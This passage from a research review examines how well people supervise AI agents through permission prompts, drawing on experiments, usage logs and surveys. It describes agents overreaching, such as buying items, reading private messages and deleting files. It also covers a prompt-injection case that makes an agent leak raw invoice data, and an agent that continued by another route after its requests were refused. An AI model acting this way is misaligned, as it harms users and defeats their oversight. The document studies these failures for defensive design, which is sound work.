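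Training might make little difference for add-ons. The user in the worked example misses 60% of malicious ones. If training cut the odds of a miss by 9.5%, that user would miss about 58%, and the chance of having at least one malicious add-on among 20 would fall from 12.6% to 12.1%.

One reason for the small effect is that employees barely looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who received one but didn't finish it. They may have been more careful people to begin with. Ho and colleagues think the training itself probably helped, since employees who finished a static page of advice showed no such benefit, but they leave the question open. Li and colleagues' simulator would have the advantage of being interactive, but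 an employer or a software company couldn't rely on people to finish it, as Li and colleagues could with their paid participants.

Other studies have reported larger gains. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) credits a 12-month programme of simulated emails and immediate feedback with a 52% reduction in susceptibility. The monthly failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August, then averaged 4.2% in the last quarter. Newcomers made up less than 10% of staff during hiring periods but about a quarter of those who fell for the emails. This could be because the programme had taught longer-serving staff something, or because newcomers don't yet know what a normal email from their employer looks like. A fall over time is weaker evidence than a comparison with an untrained group, because the emails may get easier to spot. The researchers acknowledge that they could not fully remove such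 influences.

The content of training may matter as well. In a 2017 experiment summarised in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), Jensen, Dinger, Wright and Thatcher gave 355 university students and staff rules for spotting phishing, mindfulness training or no training. Those given mindfulness training were less susceptible to phishing than both of the other groups. This is encouraging for add-ons, where attackers can change their methods faster than anyone can update a list of rules. It also fits Li and colleagues' finding that participants who relied on their own judgement to question an agent's output noticed more attacks than average, though still only 19.6%.

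Training would be easier to time well for add-ons than for email, because people install add-ons far less often than they open messages, and a host could give a short lesson just as they decide whether to install one. But no lesson can teach users to spot a poisoned instruction that the host doesn't display, unlike the sender's address that employees can learn to check in an email.

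## Experiments on approving an agent's actions

A permission prompt shows users the agent's next action, so they might do better at approving actions than at inspecting add-ons. Two experiments from August 2026 measured how often people refuse actions they should refuse. In one, people outside the software industry stopped about 60% of the actions that went beyond their request. In the other, paid testers doing coding work stopped 14% of dangerous commands. How well prompts can protect ordinary users depends largely on the reason for this gap.

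### One dangerous command among ordinary ones

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, can ask the user before it runs a command. In its auto mode, a classifier checks each action instead and blocks those it rates as risky. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares these two approaches. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

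The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they refused.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, so adding a person as a second check would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers would have caught about 16 if their refusals had been unrelated to auto mode's. The commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

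Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. The drop looks like approval fatigue, but the late group may have contained more careless testers to begin with, because people who click quickly get through more prompts. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw a dangerous command that late or whether its timing was randomized.

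The testers also had nothing of their own to lose. Someone who approves a destructive command in a disposable environment may have correctly judged that it would do no harm there. People working on their own projects might refuse more often. However, the testers knew about the evaluation, which if anything should have made them more careful.

Anthropic published the result to justify making auto mode the default a week later. That interest casts more doubt on the comparison between people and the classifier than on the figure for people. Anthropic doesn't list the commands, and it designed the classifier to block irreversible and destructive actions, so a test made of clearly dangerous commands favors the classifier. The article also gives no false-alarm rate for people or software on this test, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In a blog post that reuses Anthropic's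 title, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. He noted that 11% of the commands would still have gone through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on prompt injection.

### Eighteen actions in one day

In the same week, Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people much closer to the ordinary user. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a scripted assistant through a simulated day of email, a trip to the airport and some tidying up afterwards. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the user's requests. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. Every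 prompt described the action in plain language and gave the amount, recipient or data involved.

Yan compared three designs. One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. For a second group of 44, a model let eight actions run and referred the other ten to them, including all seven cases of overreach. A third group of 35 set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. The first group blocked 59.6% of the overreach, the second 53.9% and the third 39.6%.

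The table gives the share of people who approved each overreach action when a prompt asked them about it.

| Overreach action | Asked about everything | Model passed on doubtful actions | Own rule was "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
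| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, whether or not the participant minded. Hardly anyone objected to one such action, a phone call to the airport. Excluding that call, the group that saw every action stopped about two-thirds of the overreach. In this group, 94% of the necessary actions still went ahead, so people weren't simply refusing everything. But about a third of them let the assistant permanently delete a work record or read their private messages, neither of which they had asked for.

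The second group's result is more worrying for systems that combine software with human approval. The model had identified every case of overreach, but the participants still approved 46% of them. They did no better than the first group, even though they had fewer prompts to answer.

Yan worked alone, and the participants risked no money or data of their own. The assignment to groups was only partly random, because Yan later recruited extra people solely for the rules group. Those extra people don't affect the 59.6% figure, which comes from the original random assignment, but that figure is based on just 34 people.

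### Why 60% in one study and 14% in the other

Expertise can't explain the difference, because Anthropic's chart describes its testers as developers, and they did far worse than people who had never worked in software. The absence of real stakes doesn't explain much either, since neither study put anything real at risk. But Yan's participants were given a story in which the bank account and the messages were theirs, which may have made them more protective than testers who knew their environment was artificial.

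Yan's participants only had to remember what they had asked for, while a tester looking at a command has to work out what it does before judging whether it belongs. This may explain the gap, which at first seems more surprising given the definition of a bad action, because a clearly dangerous command should be easier to refuse than $12 of insurance.

Session length explains only part of the difference between the two studies. Yan's participants saw at most 18 actions, while some of Anthropic's testers had answered more than 50 prompts before the dangerous one. But even testers who met it early refused it only about 17% of the time. Fatigue within the session can account for the fall from 17% to 5%, but hardly for the gap between 17% and 60%. People may, however, arrive with habits from earlier sessions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners,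 found that how closely they watch an agent depends on their trust in it, time, fatigue and how risky the task feels.

Rarity is a better candidate. Overreach made up 39% of the prompts for Yan's first group, but only one in 51 for a tester who met the dangerous command after 50 harmless ones. The prevalence effect should make that tester much more reluctant to refuse. Yan's other groups allow a partial check. Overreach made up 70% of the prompts that the model passed on to users and 52% of those that came from "ask" rules. If rarity mattered at these levels, people should have refused most in the 70% group, but they didn't. However, all three shares are far above those in most prevalence experiments, so the effect could still be strong at one in 51.

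Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, the figure that would help most in explaining why they stopped a smaller share of bad actions than Yan's first group. Yan's group refused about 6% of the necessary actions. Under the standard signal detection model, testers who could tell bad actions from good ones as well as Yan's group could, but stopped only 13.6% of the bad ones, would have refused about two harmless prompts in 1,000. If the testers refused something like 3%, the share that Claude Code users refuse in everyday use, then greater reluctance to refuse can't be the whole explanation, and they were also worse at telling bad actions from good ones.

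They may have been worse at it because of what the prompt contained. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports about agents and users' files, traces 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command instead of its effect. One example is `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script. A layperson can't evaluate that command, and an expert would have to open the script to do so.

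Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, varied only this information. They gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In a typical case, the user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note make the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both permitted, so nothing in the request looks wrong. Twenty people used each of four prompts.

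| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 s |
| The exact file, recipient and other inputs | 43% | 90% | 23 s |
| Also the user's original restriction and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 s |

The consequence prompt quoted the user's restriction, stated that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and linked to the events that proved it. It left the decision to the user. This prompt cut unsafe approvals by more than half compared with the shortest one. Users also refused slightly more legitimate requests, but that increase was too small to explain the drop in unsafe approvals, so they were better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones.

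Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. After adjustment, the consequence prompt did 7.9 percentage points better than the plain log, but the interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so the difference could be chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, the two prompts did equally badly, with 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 for each. The experiment also assumed that the statements about consequences were correct. In a separate test, the monitoring software that has to produce those statements detected 107 of 120 violations.

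The worst prompt is the most useful for understanding why the other two studies got conflicting results. It left out the restriction and the history, yet people still stopped 45% of the unsafe requests, about three times the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped an obviously dangerous command. The comparison is rough because the studies used different people and tasks, but a difference that large suggests that wording isn't the main reason the testers did so badly.

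Participants in the studies by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues had no task other than reviewing. Yan told people to make decisions as the assistant acted, "like supervising a new assistant". Anthropic's testers had code to produce, and the prompts interrupted them. The experts in the mock directory differed from those in the compromised-agent experiment in the same way. Divided attention and rarity together are the most likely explanation for most of the gap, and plain language and a familiar standard probably contributed too.

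If that's right, the 60% is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. Like the testers, someone who has asked an agent to book a trip is busy with something else, and nearly every prompt they see is harmless. That holds even if the prompts are as clear as Yan's. An experiment to separate the causes would have to put Yan's plainly worded actions into a long working session, at a rate of about one in 50. Hossain and colleagues recommend varying how common violations are, because they expect habit to become the dominant risk when violations are rare.

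Better prompts also take longer to answer. People spent 33 seconds on the consequence prompt, so 50 approvals would take about 28 minutes, compared with 14 minutes for the short description. If only one request in 100 were unsafe, people with either set of error rates would turn down about 18 legitimate requests for each unsafe one they stopped, which few users would tolerate for long.

### Requests for data the task does not need

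Plain language helps users much less when they lack a standard to judge by. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people through Prolific and excluded two for invalid responses. Participants imagined training a personal assistant and answered 20 questions about which data it could share with tools, such as a travel booking service. In five of the questions, the assistant also asked for data that the tool didn't need. The researchers first asked participants about their privacy concerns to make them more cautious, and every question included a warning that the assistant or its tools might request too much.

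Before deciding on permissions, participants also identified the data they thought each task required. They shared unneeded items about 78% of the time when they mistakenly thought the items were necessary, and still shared them about 38% of the time when they correctly judged them unnecessary. Correcting the mistake would therefore reduce unnecessary sharing but leave a good deal of it.

People seem to have judged requests by how sensitive the data sounded. They withheld social security numbers in 46% of cases and passport information in 54%, even where the task called for them. But they shared the name of a work chat space unnecessarily in 89% of cases, probably because it sounded harmless and they weren't sure whether the tool needed it. Judging by sensitivity would protect people from some of the worst requests, but an attacker would often succeed by asking for ordinary-looking data,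 or for a passport number in the middle of a flight booking.

Participants made hypothetical choices about invented tasks. The researchers also decided what each tool needed, and a participant might reasonably share a little more for convenience. But the study helps explain Yan's better result. "Read your private messages" and "passport information" are both plain descriptions, but Yan's participants knew what they had asked the assistant to do, while Wu and colleagues' participants had to guess what a stranger's software required. A request from a newly installed add-on is usually more like the requests in Wu and colleagues' study.

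### Rules set in advance

Yan's third group, which set rules in advance, blocked the least overreach. The hope was that people would judge better by deciding calmly beforehand than when interrupted. But participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules (81%), "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four categories. Most decisions therefore came back as prompts during the day, and participants approved 133 of the 199 overreach actions in those prompts (66.8%).

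That rate isn't directly comparable with the 40% in the group that saw every action. People who had chosen "never" didn't get the prompt, so those who got it may have been more permissive. Counting automatic decisions as well avoids this problem. On that measure, 60% of all overreach went ahead under users' own rules, against 40% when users saw every action. Yan's study can't show why, but setting some rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The late recruitment doesn't seem to be responsible, because the difference in blocking was slightly larger in the original random sample (25 percentage points instead of 20), although only 16 people in that sample had set rules.

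Choosing "ask" is often reasonable, because a "never" rule on sending would stop a dinner reply as well as an unwanted public post. Only 10 of the 35 participants chose "never" for private information, where it would have blocked only overreach, because both private-information actions in the simulated day were overreach. But participants couldn't have known that in advance. Their later approvals are harder to excuse, because some contradicted their own earlier answers. Before the day began, participants had answered "never" to examples matching 56 of the overreach actions that later reached them as prompts, and they approved 24 of the 56.

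Setting rules reduced the prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but it didn't reliably save time once Yan counted setup time. Participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, so users' sense of control is a poor guide to which design protects them.

Users may find narrower rules easier to commit to. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a permission layer for MCP. An ordinary MCP host offers "Allow" or "Always Allow" for a whole tool. If the user picks "Always Allow" for a file-search tool while the agent is looking through sales documents, the agent can later search the entire home folder without further approval. ConLeash offers narrower choices, such as allowing access to only the current file or folder, and prompts the user again if the agent goes beyond what they allowed.

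In a test, 16 people chose a standing permission in 46% of decisions with these limited options and in 13% with the ordinary ones. Fifteen of the 16 preferred ConLeash. The participants came from departmental mailing lists and LinkedIn and already used AI agents, so they were probably more technical than Yan's participants. The comparison still suggests that people are more willing to give standing permission for something concrete than for a broad category like "delete something".

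The main results cover which options people picked and liked, but not how often they refused an action that crossed the limit. They could approve such an action too, as Yan's participants often did. Narrower permissions more clearly help careless users. Thirteen of the 16 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. When people click without reading, permission for one folder exposes much less than permission for every file the tool can reach.

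### When to interrupt

When a prompt appears also affects how much work it takes to answer. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) compared checking an agent's work at selected points with checking it only at the end. If each step has a 90% chance of being right, ten steps in a row will all be right only about 35% of the time (0.9^10), and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. They used a model to place checkpoints so as to minimise the total expected time spent checking, finding errors and redoing work.

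In one experiment, 48 people from a university community supervised a simulated agent as it shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Intermediate checks reduced the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds. They saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early, but made the task slightly slower when it came late. Each check took 38% less time because people had only the latest steps to consider, and 39 of the 48 preferred intermediate checks.

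Using fewer prompts, each covering a meaningful stretch of work, is a useful idea for security. The 13.5% time saving is harder to carry over. The agent made accidental mistakes in six of every seven trials, so participants had good reason to look for them, and the study measured time and preference, not how many errors people missed. Zhou and colleagues' model also accounts only for time. It can count the seconds needed to replace a wrong item in a shopping cart, but a user can't redo an email that has already gone to a stranger. For actions like that, the researchers suggest mandatory checks regardless of how accurate the agent is. The prompt then has to come before the action, and it helps only if the person reads it.

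## Logs and surveys of how people answer permission prompts

Evidence from ordinary use is indirect, because nobody plants dangerous prompts in people's everyday work. Software companies count how often users click "allow", and researchers ask people how they decide. These sources cover far more people than the experiments on agents did, including many who were doing work they cared about. But logs don't show whether users read the prompt before clicking, and surveys show only what people believe or want to say about themselves.

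### What Claude Code users click

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, users accepted 93% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. In August, Anthropic gave the figure as 97%, so refusals had fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have started proposing fewer commands that people didn't want. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either figure, so part of the change could come from a difference in how it counted.

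Users of the same product respond very differently to plans than to single commands. In Plan Mode, which Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* describes, Claude sets out what it intends to do before it starts, and the user can edit, approve or reject the whole plan. Users reject 39% of plans. Anthropic treats the contrast as a sign that many people approve single commands by reflex. That may well be true, but people can also reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, while most single commands are routine steps. The 39% rejection rate is good evidence that users read plans, but we can't infer from it how many single commands they should have refused.

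The approval rate also leaves out everything that users have told Claude Code not to ask about. They can write an allow-rule, which lets a certain kind of command run without a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly. Anthropic reports that 5% of these rules allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python. Someone might write a Python rule to stop being asked about one test script, but the rule permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger.

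Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one. If they are shares of only those who had written a rule, about a quarter of active users wrote a broad rule.

Other users skip the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, which turns off permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% combines users who silenced one harmless command with those who turned off every check, so the 25% is more informative. A 97% approval rate covers only the prompts that users had not turned off.

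Experience seems to make people more permissive. New users auto-approve about 20% of sessions from start to finish, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on a study by Anthropic. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that experienced users auto-approve roughly twice as often, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Anthropic thinks they have moved from checking each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder notes that they don't step in much more often than beginners, and Anthropic accepts that this approach requires a user who is technical and attentive enough to notice the problem.

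Nearly all of this evidence concerns software developers. Anthropic considers approval prompts workable in Claude Code only because its average user is a developer who can read the commands. Even so, developers using Claude Code showed approval fatigue within weeks. For Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, the company decided that a non-technical person shouldn't be expected to judge the commands.

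### Why the approval rate can't show who is reading

Suppose an agent shows Anna and Ben 1,000 prompts each, and one prompt in each set is dangerous. Anna reads every prompt. She refuses the dangerous one and 29 harmless ones, perhaps because a command would run in the wrong folder or because she has changed her mind about the task. Ben reads none of the prompts and refuses 30 at moments when he wants the agent to stop.

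| | Anna, who reads every prompt | Ben, who reads none |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts refused | 30 | 30 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Chance of stopping the dangerous command | 100% | 3% |

Their approval rates are identical because dangerous prompts are too rare to affect the total. With the base rate b, the detection rate d and the share of harmless requests refused f,

approval rate = 1 − [b × d + (1 − b) × f]

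When b, the share of requests that are dangerous, is one in 1,000, raising d, the share of dangerous requests that people refuse, from zero to 100% lowers the approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. The approval rate depends almost entirely on f, the share of harmless requests that people refuse. A perfect judge who refused only the dangerous command would approve 99.9% of prompts and, judged by approval rate, would look more careless than Ben.

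More detailed logs could distinguish Anna from Ben. Anna would take longer to answer long commands than short ones and would refuse requests to delete files more often than requests to read them, while Ben would do neither. A company could also plant a dangerous prompt, as Anthropic did with its 1,053 paid testers, or check whether users had approved actions that turned out to be harmful.

Anthropic has published something close to the last of these. It had a model review sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, and grade how harmful each one was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval therefore lets some serious actions through,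 but flagged sessions are not typical, and people who choose manual approval may do different work from those who use auto mode. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmful actions users refused, so nobody can calculate a detection rate.

Some users catch an agent when it overreaches. To test its classifier, Anthropic gathered 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached, some of them actions that its employees had refused. In March Anthropic conceded that handing the decision to the classifier was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

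### Android permissions in 2011

Installing a phone app is the closest precedent for connecting an add-on. In 2011, anyone who installed an Android app saw a list of the permissions it would get and had to accept all of them or cancel. Google did not review apps then, so the list was the user's main protection.

Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), tested whether people used Android's permission list when installing apps. They met 25 Android users in a coffee shop and asked them to install a coupon app on their own phones, without mentioning security. Of the 24 whose attention the researchers could judge, four (17%) looked at the permissions, ten knew about the list but skipped it, and ten didn't know it existed. Two of the people who didn't know about the list thought the page contained legal terms.

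Three of the people who skipped the list said they used to read it. One participant had once worried about apps that requested her location, but so many did that she gradually stopped caring. About 90% of apps showed at least one permission warning, so people could learn very little from a warning about whether an app was unusual.

Reading the list would not have helped most people much. In an online survey, Felt and colleagues asked Android users three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only 8 of 302 people answered all three correctly. An answer counted as correct only if it included every correct option and no wrong one, though about half of all answers included at least one correct option. Many of the mistakes had an obvious cause in Android's design. For example, Android listed the permission to make phone calls under the heading "Services that cost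 you money", and almost as many people thought it let an app charge their credit card as thought it let the app place calls.

Even when the coffee-shop participants explained the permissions of an app they already used, they got only 39% right on average. Nine of 25 correctly answered whether the app could send text messages without their knowledge, which is no better than guessing. Many assumed that a permission covering "phone calls" or "network communication" must include texts. To know what an app can't do, a user has to know which other permissions exist, and Android had 134 permissions.

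Five of the 25 did much better. They had paid attention to permissions at some point and could explain at least 70% of those they were shown. Only two of the five had ever cancelled an installation because of what they read.

### Browser warnings that people heeded

A year later, a much larger study gave a more favourable picture of users. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million full-page security warnings that Firefox and Chrome had shown during normal browsing. Malware and phishing warnings appear when an address is on a list of dangerous sites. An SSL warning appears when the browser can't confirm a secure connection to the right site. The cause may be an attack, but it is often a mistake by the site's owner. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked through to reach the page.

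| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people obeyed five of the six warnings. The exception was Chrome's SSL warning, and Akhawe and Felt thought repetition might be one reason. Firefox remembered when a user had accepted a site, but Chrome asked again on every visit. If someone left one site after a warning but accepted the warning on a second site and visited it nine times, Firefox would record two warnings and a click-through rate of 50%, while Chrome would record ten warnings and a rate of 90% for the same decisions. The approval rates of two agents could differ for the same reason if only one of them remembers approvals.

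People's responses to different errors also showed signs of fatigue. Chrome users clicked through 82% of the most common kind of SSL warning and 57% of warnings about expired certificates, which were rarer. They were also faster with the common kind, clicking through about half within 1.7 seconds, compared with 2.7 seconds for expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt couldn't tell which warnings were false alarms, so some of the fast clicks may have been correct.

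Technical skill did not clearly make people more likely to heed warnings. People who used Chrome's experimental daily version clicked through 55% of malware warnings, more than twice the rate among users of the ordinary version. Akhawe and Felt assumed these users were more technical but didn't check, and the pattern did not hold for every type of warning.

Two laboratory studies of nearly the same Firefox warning recorded click-through rates between 55% and 80%, far above the 33% in real browsing. In one study, 46% of participants explained that they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. The same reasons may have lowered the 13.6% refusal rate among Anthropic's testers.

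The good results for malware and phishing warnings don't apply to permission prompts. Those warnings appear when software has already identified a site as dangerous, and the software is almost always right, so the user only has to obey. A permission prompt appears before both harmless and harmful commands, and the user has to tell them apart, which is even harder when harmful ones are rare. Permission prompts are more like the common SSL warning, because people have usually been right to click through both.

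### Habituation over days and weeks

Tiredness explains this only in part. People also habituate, meaning that their response to something that keeps recurring weakens without any decision to stop paying attention. In *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017) used brain scans and eye tracking to follow habituation across a five-day working week. The pattern resembled earlier findings from single sessions, which suggests that short experiments are a reasonable guide to how attention declines over several days.

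In a later field experiment, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured whether people still acted on permission warnings after three weeks (*Tuning Out Security Warnings*, 2018). Compliance fell substantially, but it fell much less among people whose warnings kept changing in appearance, and it stayed high among them to the end. A summary from the researchers' university reports that people heeded the changing warnings 20 percent more of the time (BYU Marriott School of Business, *Paying Attention to Notifications*, 2018).

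An agent's host could easily vary the look of its prompts. Since the experiment lasted three weeks, it can't show whether people would eventually get used to varied prompts too. A new colour or layout also adds no information, so someone who looks again at `python3 setup.py` still won't know what the script does.

### Asking less often

Designers have tried both to improve prompts and to show fewer of them. After the 2013 results, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues tested six new versions of Chrome's SSL warning on real users, varying the images, the style and the number of steps needed to proceed. Google also stopped interrupting many users with websites' requests to send notifications.

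People mostly decline or ignore websites' requests to send notifications. In Chrome's usage data, users granted about 10% of these requests on desktop computers, compared with 97% for Claude Code's prompts. Both rates could come from people who don't read the prompts and habitually choose the answer that lets them continue what they were doing. Refusing a website's notifications has no downside for the user, while refusing an agent's command can hold up the work.

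Around 2020, Chrome introduced a quieter prompt that doesn't demand an answer. According to *Don't Interrupt Me* (Harbach, Bilogrevic and colleagues, 2024), a site gets the quiet version if its requests are among the 5% that users grant least often, and a user gets it after refusing three requests in a row within 28 days, or by choosing it in the settings. In Google's test, refusals fell by 30% on average, while grants fell by only 5%. A site can also earn back the normal prompt if its acceptance rate improves, which gives its developers a reason to ask at a better moment (Chromium Blog). More recently, Chrome has begun to withdraw notification permission from sites that people ignore (Tech Newsday, *Google's latest Chrome update blocks unwanted website notifications for users*). It tells users when it does so, and they can reverse the change.

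This approach suits notifications because a wrong guess only means that the user misses a message from a website. If an agent's host learned from past answers in the same way, it would mostly learn to approve, and a wrong guess could result in a deleted folder.

Anthropic also reduced prompts by adding a sandbox to Claude Code. The sandbox lets the agent read files and change those in its workspace, but blocks network access by default. Commands within these limits no longer need approval, which cut the number of prompts by 84%. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends allow-rules broad enough to permit any program, because they would let commands bypass the classifier. It restores them when the user leaves auto mode.

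Privacy International compared agents' prompts to cookie banners, which probably cause the same fatigue, but it offers no measurements. The Android and browser studies are stronger evidence.

### What software practitioners say they do

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Larissa Salerno and colleagues asked software practitioners about agents' permission prompts. They interviewed 18 between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. They found participants through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, so people with strong views about agents may be overrepresented. About 70% of the survey group had at least six years' experience in IT.

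Nearly half of respondents (47.7%) said they read permission requests carefully, a third (33.6%) said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose several answers, so these groups overlap. A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues consider an underestimate. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones: "So after that, I stopped caring". Another, who had three hours to deliver some work, said they told the agent to just generate it, then tested the result without reading anything.

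Respondents say they check some requests more carefully than others, though they may not do so in practice. About three-quarters (76.6%) said they take more care when an agent wants to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do when a request is unexpected. This would be a sensible way to use limited attention, but it works only if the prompt makes the danger visible, which is difficult when a harmful action can look like an ordinary one.

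More than half also said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7%), to email or other personal information (58.9%), or to administrator-level control of the computer (56.1%). The email figure is striking because chatbots routinely offer email connectors to the general public. Practitioners may be thinking of work tools that don't need email access.

Another weakness of counting refusals is that a log would record them as successes even if the agent went on to do what the user had objected to. One interviewee refused several requests while an agent was fixing a program. The agent eventually stopped asking but carried on, apparently by a different route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Agents often look for another way when someone blocks one, and this is usually useful. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users distinguish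 between "don't do it this way" and "don't do this at all".

They also warn hosts not to treat repeated approval as a preference. A person who has clicked "allow" fifty times may trust the agent, or may be tired or running late. When Salerno and colleagues asked what would help, respondents most often wanted a lasting record of what the agent had done (57.9%) and finer control over what it could access (56.1%).

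### Reports of damaged files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about coding agents and users' files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a flaw that nobody had yet shown to cause harm. Most came from GitHub, where developers report software faults. In one report, an agent installing an MCP server corrupted the settings file and then deleted it, so the user lost the configuration and access tokens for every server.

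The researchers labelled the causes of each report, with an AI agent doing much of the first pass and people checking its work. Failures in users' review of actions contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, agents acted under automatic approval, without a prompt. In 31, the prompt contained too little information, and six reports involved both problems. In about 70% of the 105, the only review failure was that the agent didn't ask the user.

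Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the number of prompts, which can reach hundreds in a session. Some people switch protection off for one job and leave it off. A user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The prompts can encourage this. In one example, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asked to replace a word in a single file, and the prompt included an option never to ask again about `sed -i`, a command that can rewrite any file the user can change.

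The 105 reports can't be used to estimate how often human review fails, because people have no reason to report a bad command they refused, and there is no count of the sessions in which everything went well. Thefts that are hard to notice are probably underrepresented too. Users noticed the damage immediately in 83% of the reports that covered this, while the cases in which they never noticed came from security researchers. The reports do show how serious a mistake can be. Among those that described recovery, 40% involved data or secrets that the user could not get back.

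### Stated caution and logged behaviour

In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 22.4% said they refuse blanket permission and prefer to be asked each time. In Anthropic's logs, 38% of Claude Code users had neither used bypass mode nor clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. These results are at least compatible, but any comparison is rough because the survey and the logs cover different people.

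The claim by nearly half of respondents that they read requests carefully is harder to accept. A 97% approval rate doesn't disprove it, as Anna's example shows, but the Android study by Felt and colleagues gives a reason to doubt it. In their survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at the permissions of the last app they installed, almost exactly the share who did so in the coffee shop. However, 56.7% said they had at some point decided against an app because of its permissions. When the researchers asked the same question in person and requested details, only 5 of 25 (20%) could supply them. People seem to describe a particular recent occasion fairly well but to exaggerate their caution when they make general claims, such as that they read permission requests carefully.

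What people say and what they allow differ most on private data. Most practitioners say they would never let an agent have it, yet many Claude Code users have written a rule that allows any Python program to run. Outside a sandbox, such a program can open any file that its user can open. Someone can sincerely object to giving an agent private data and still write this rule, because its text mentions only Python, not the saved passwords and private documents it makes accessible.

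## What browser-extension stores and app stores show about curation

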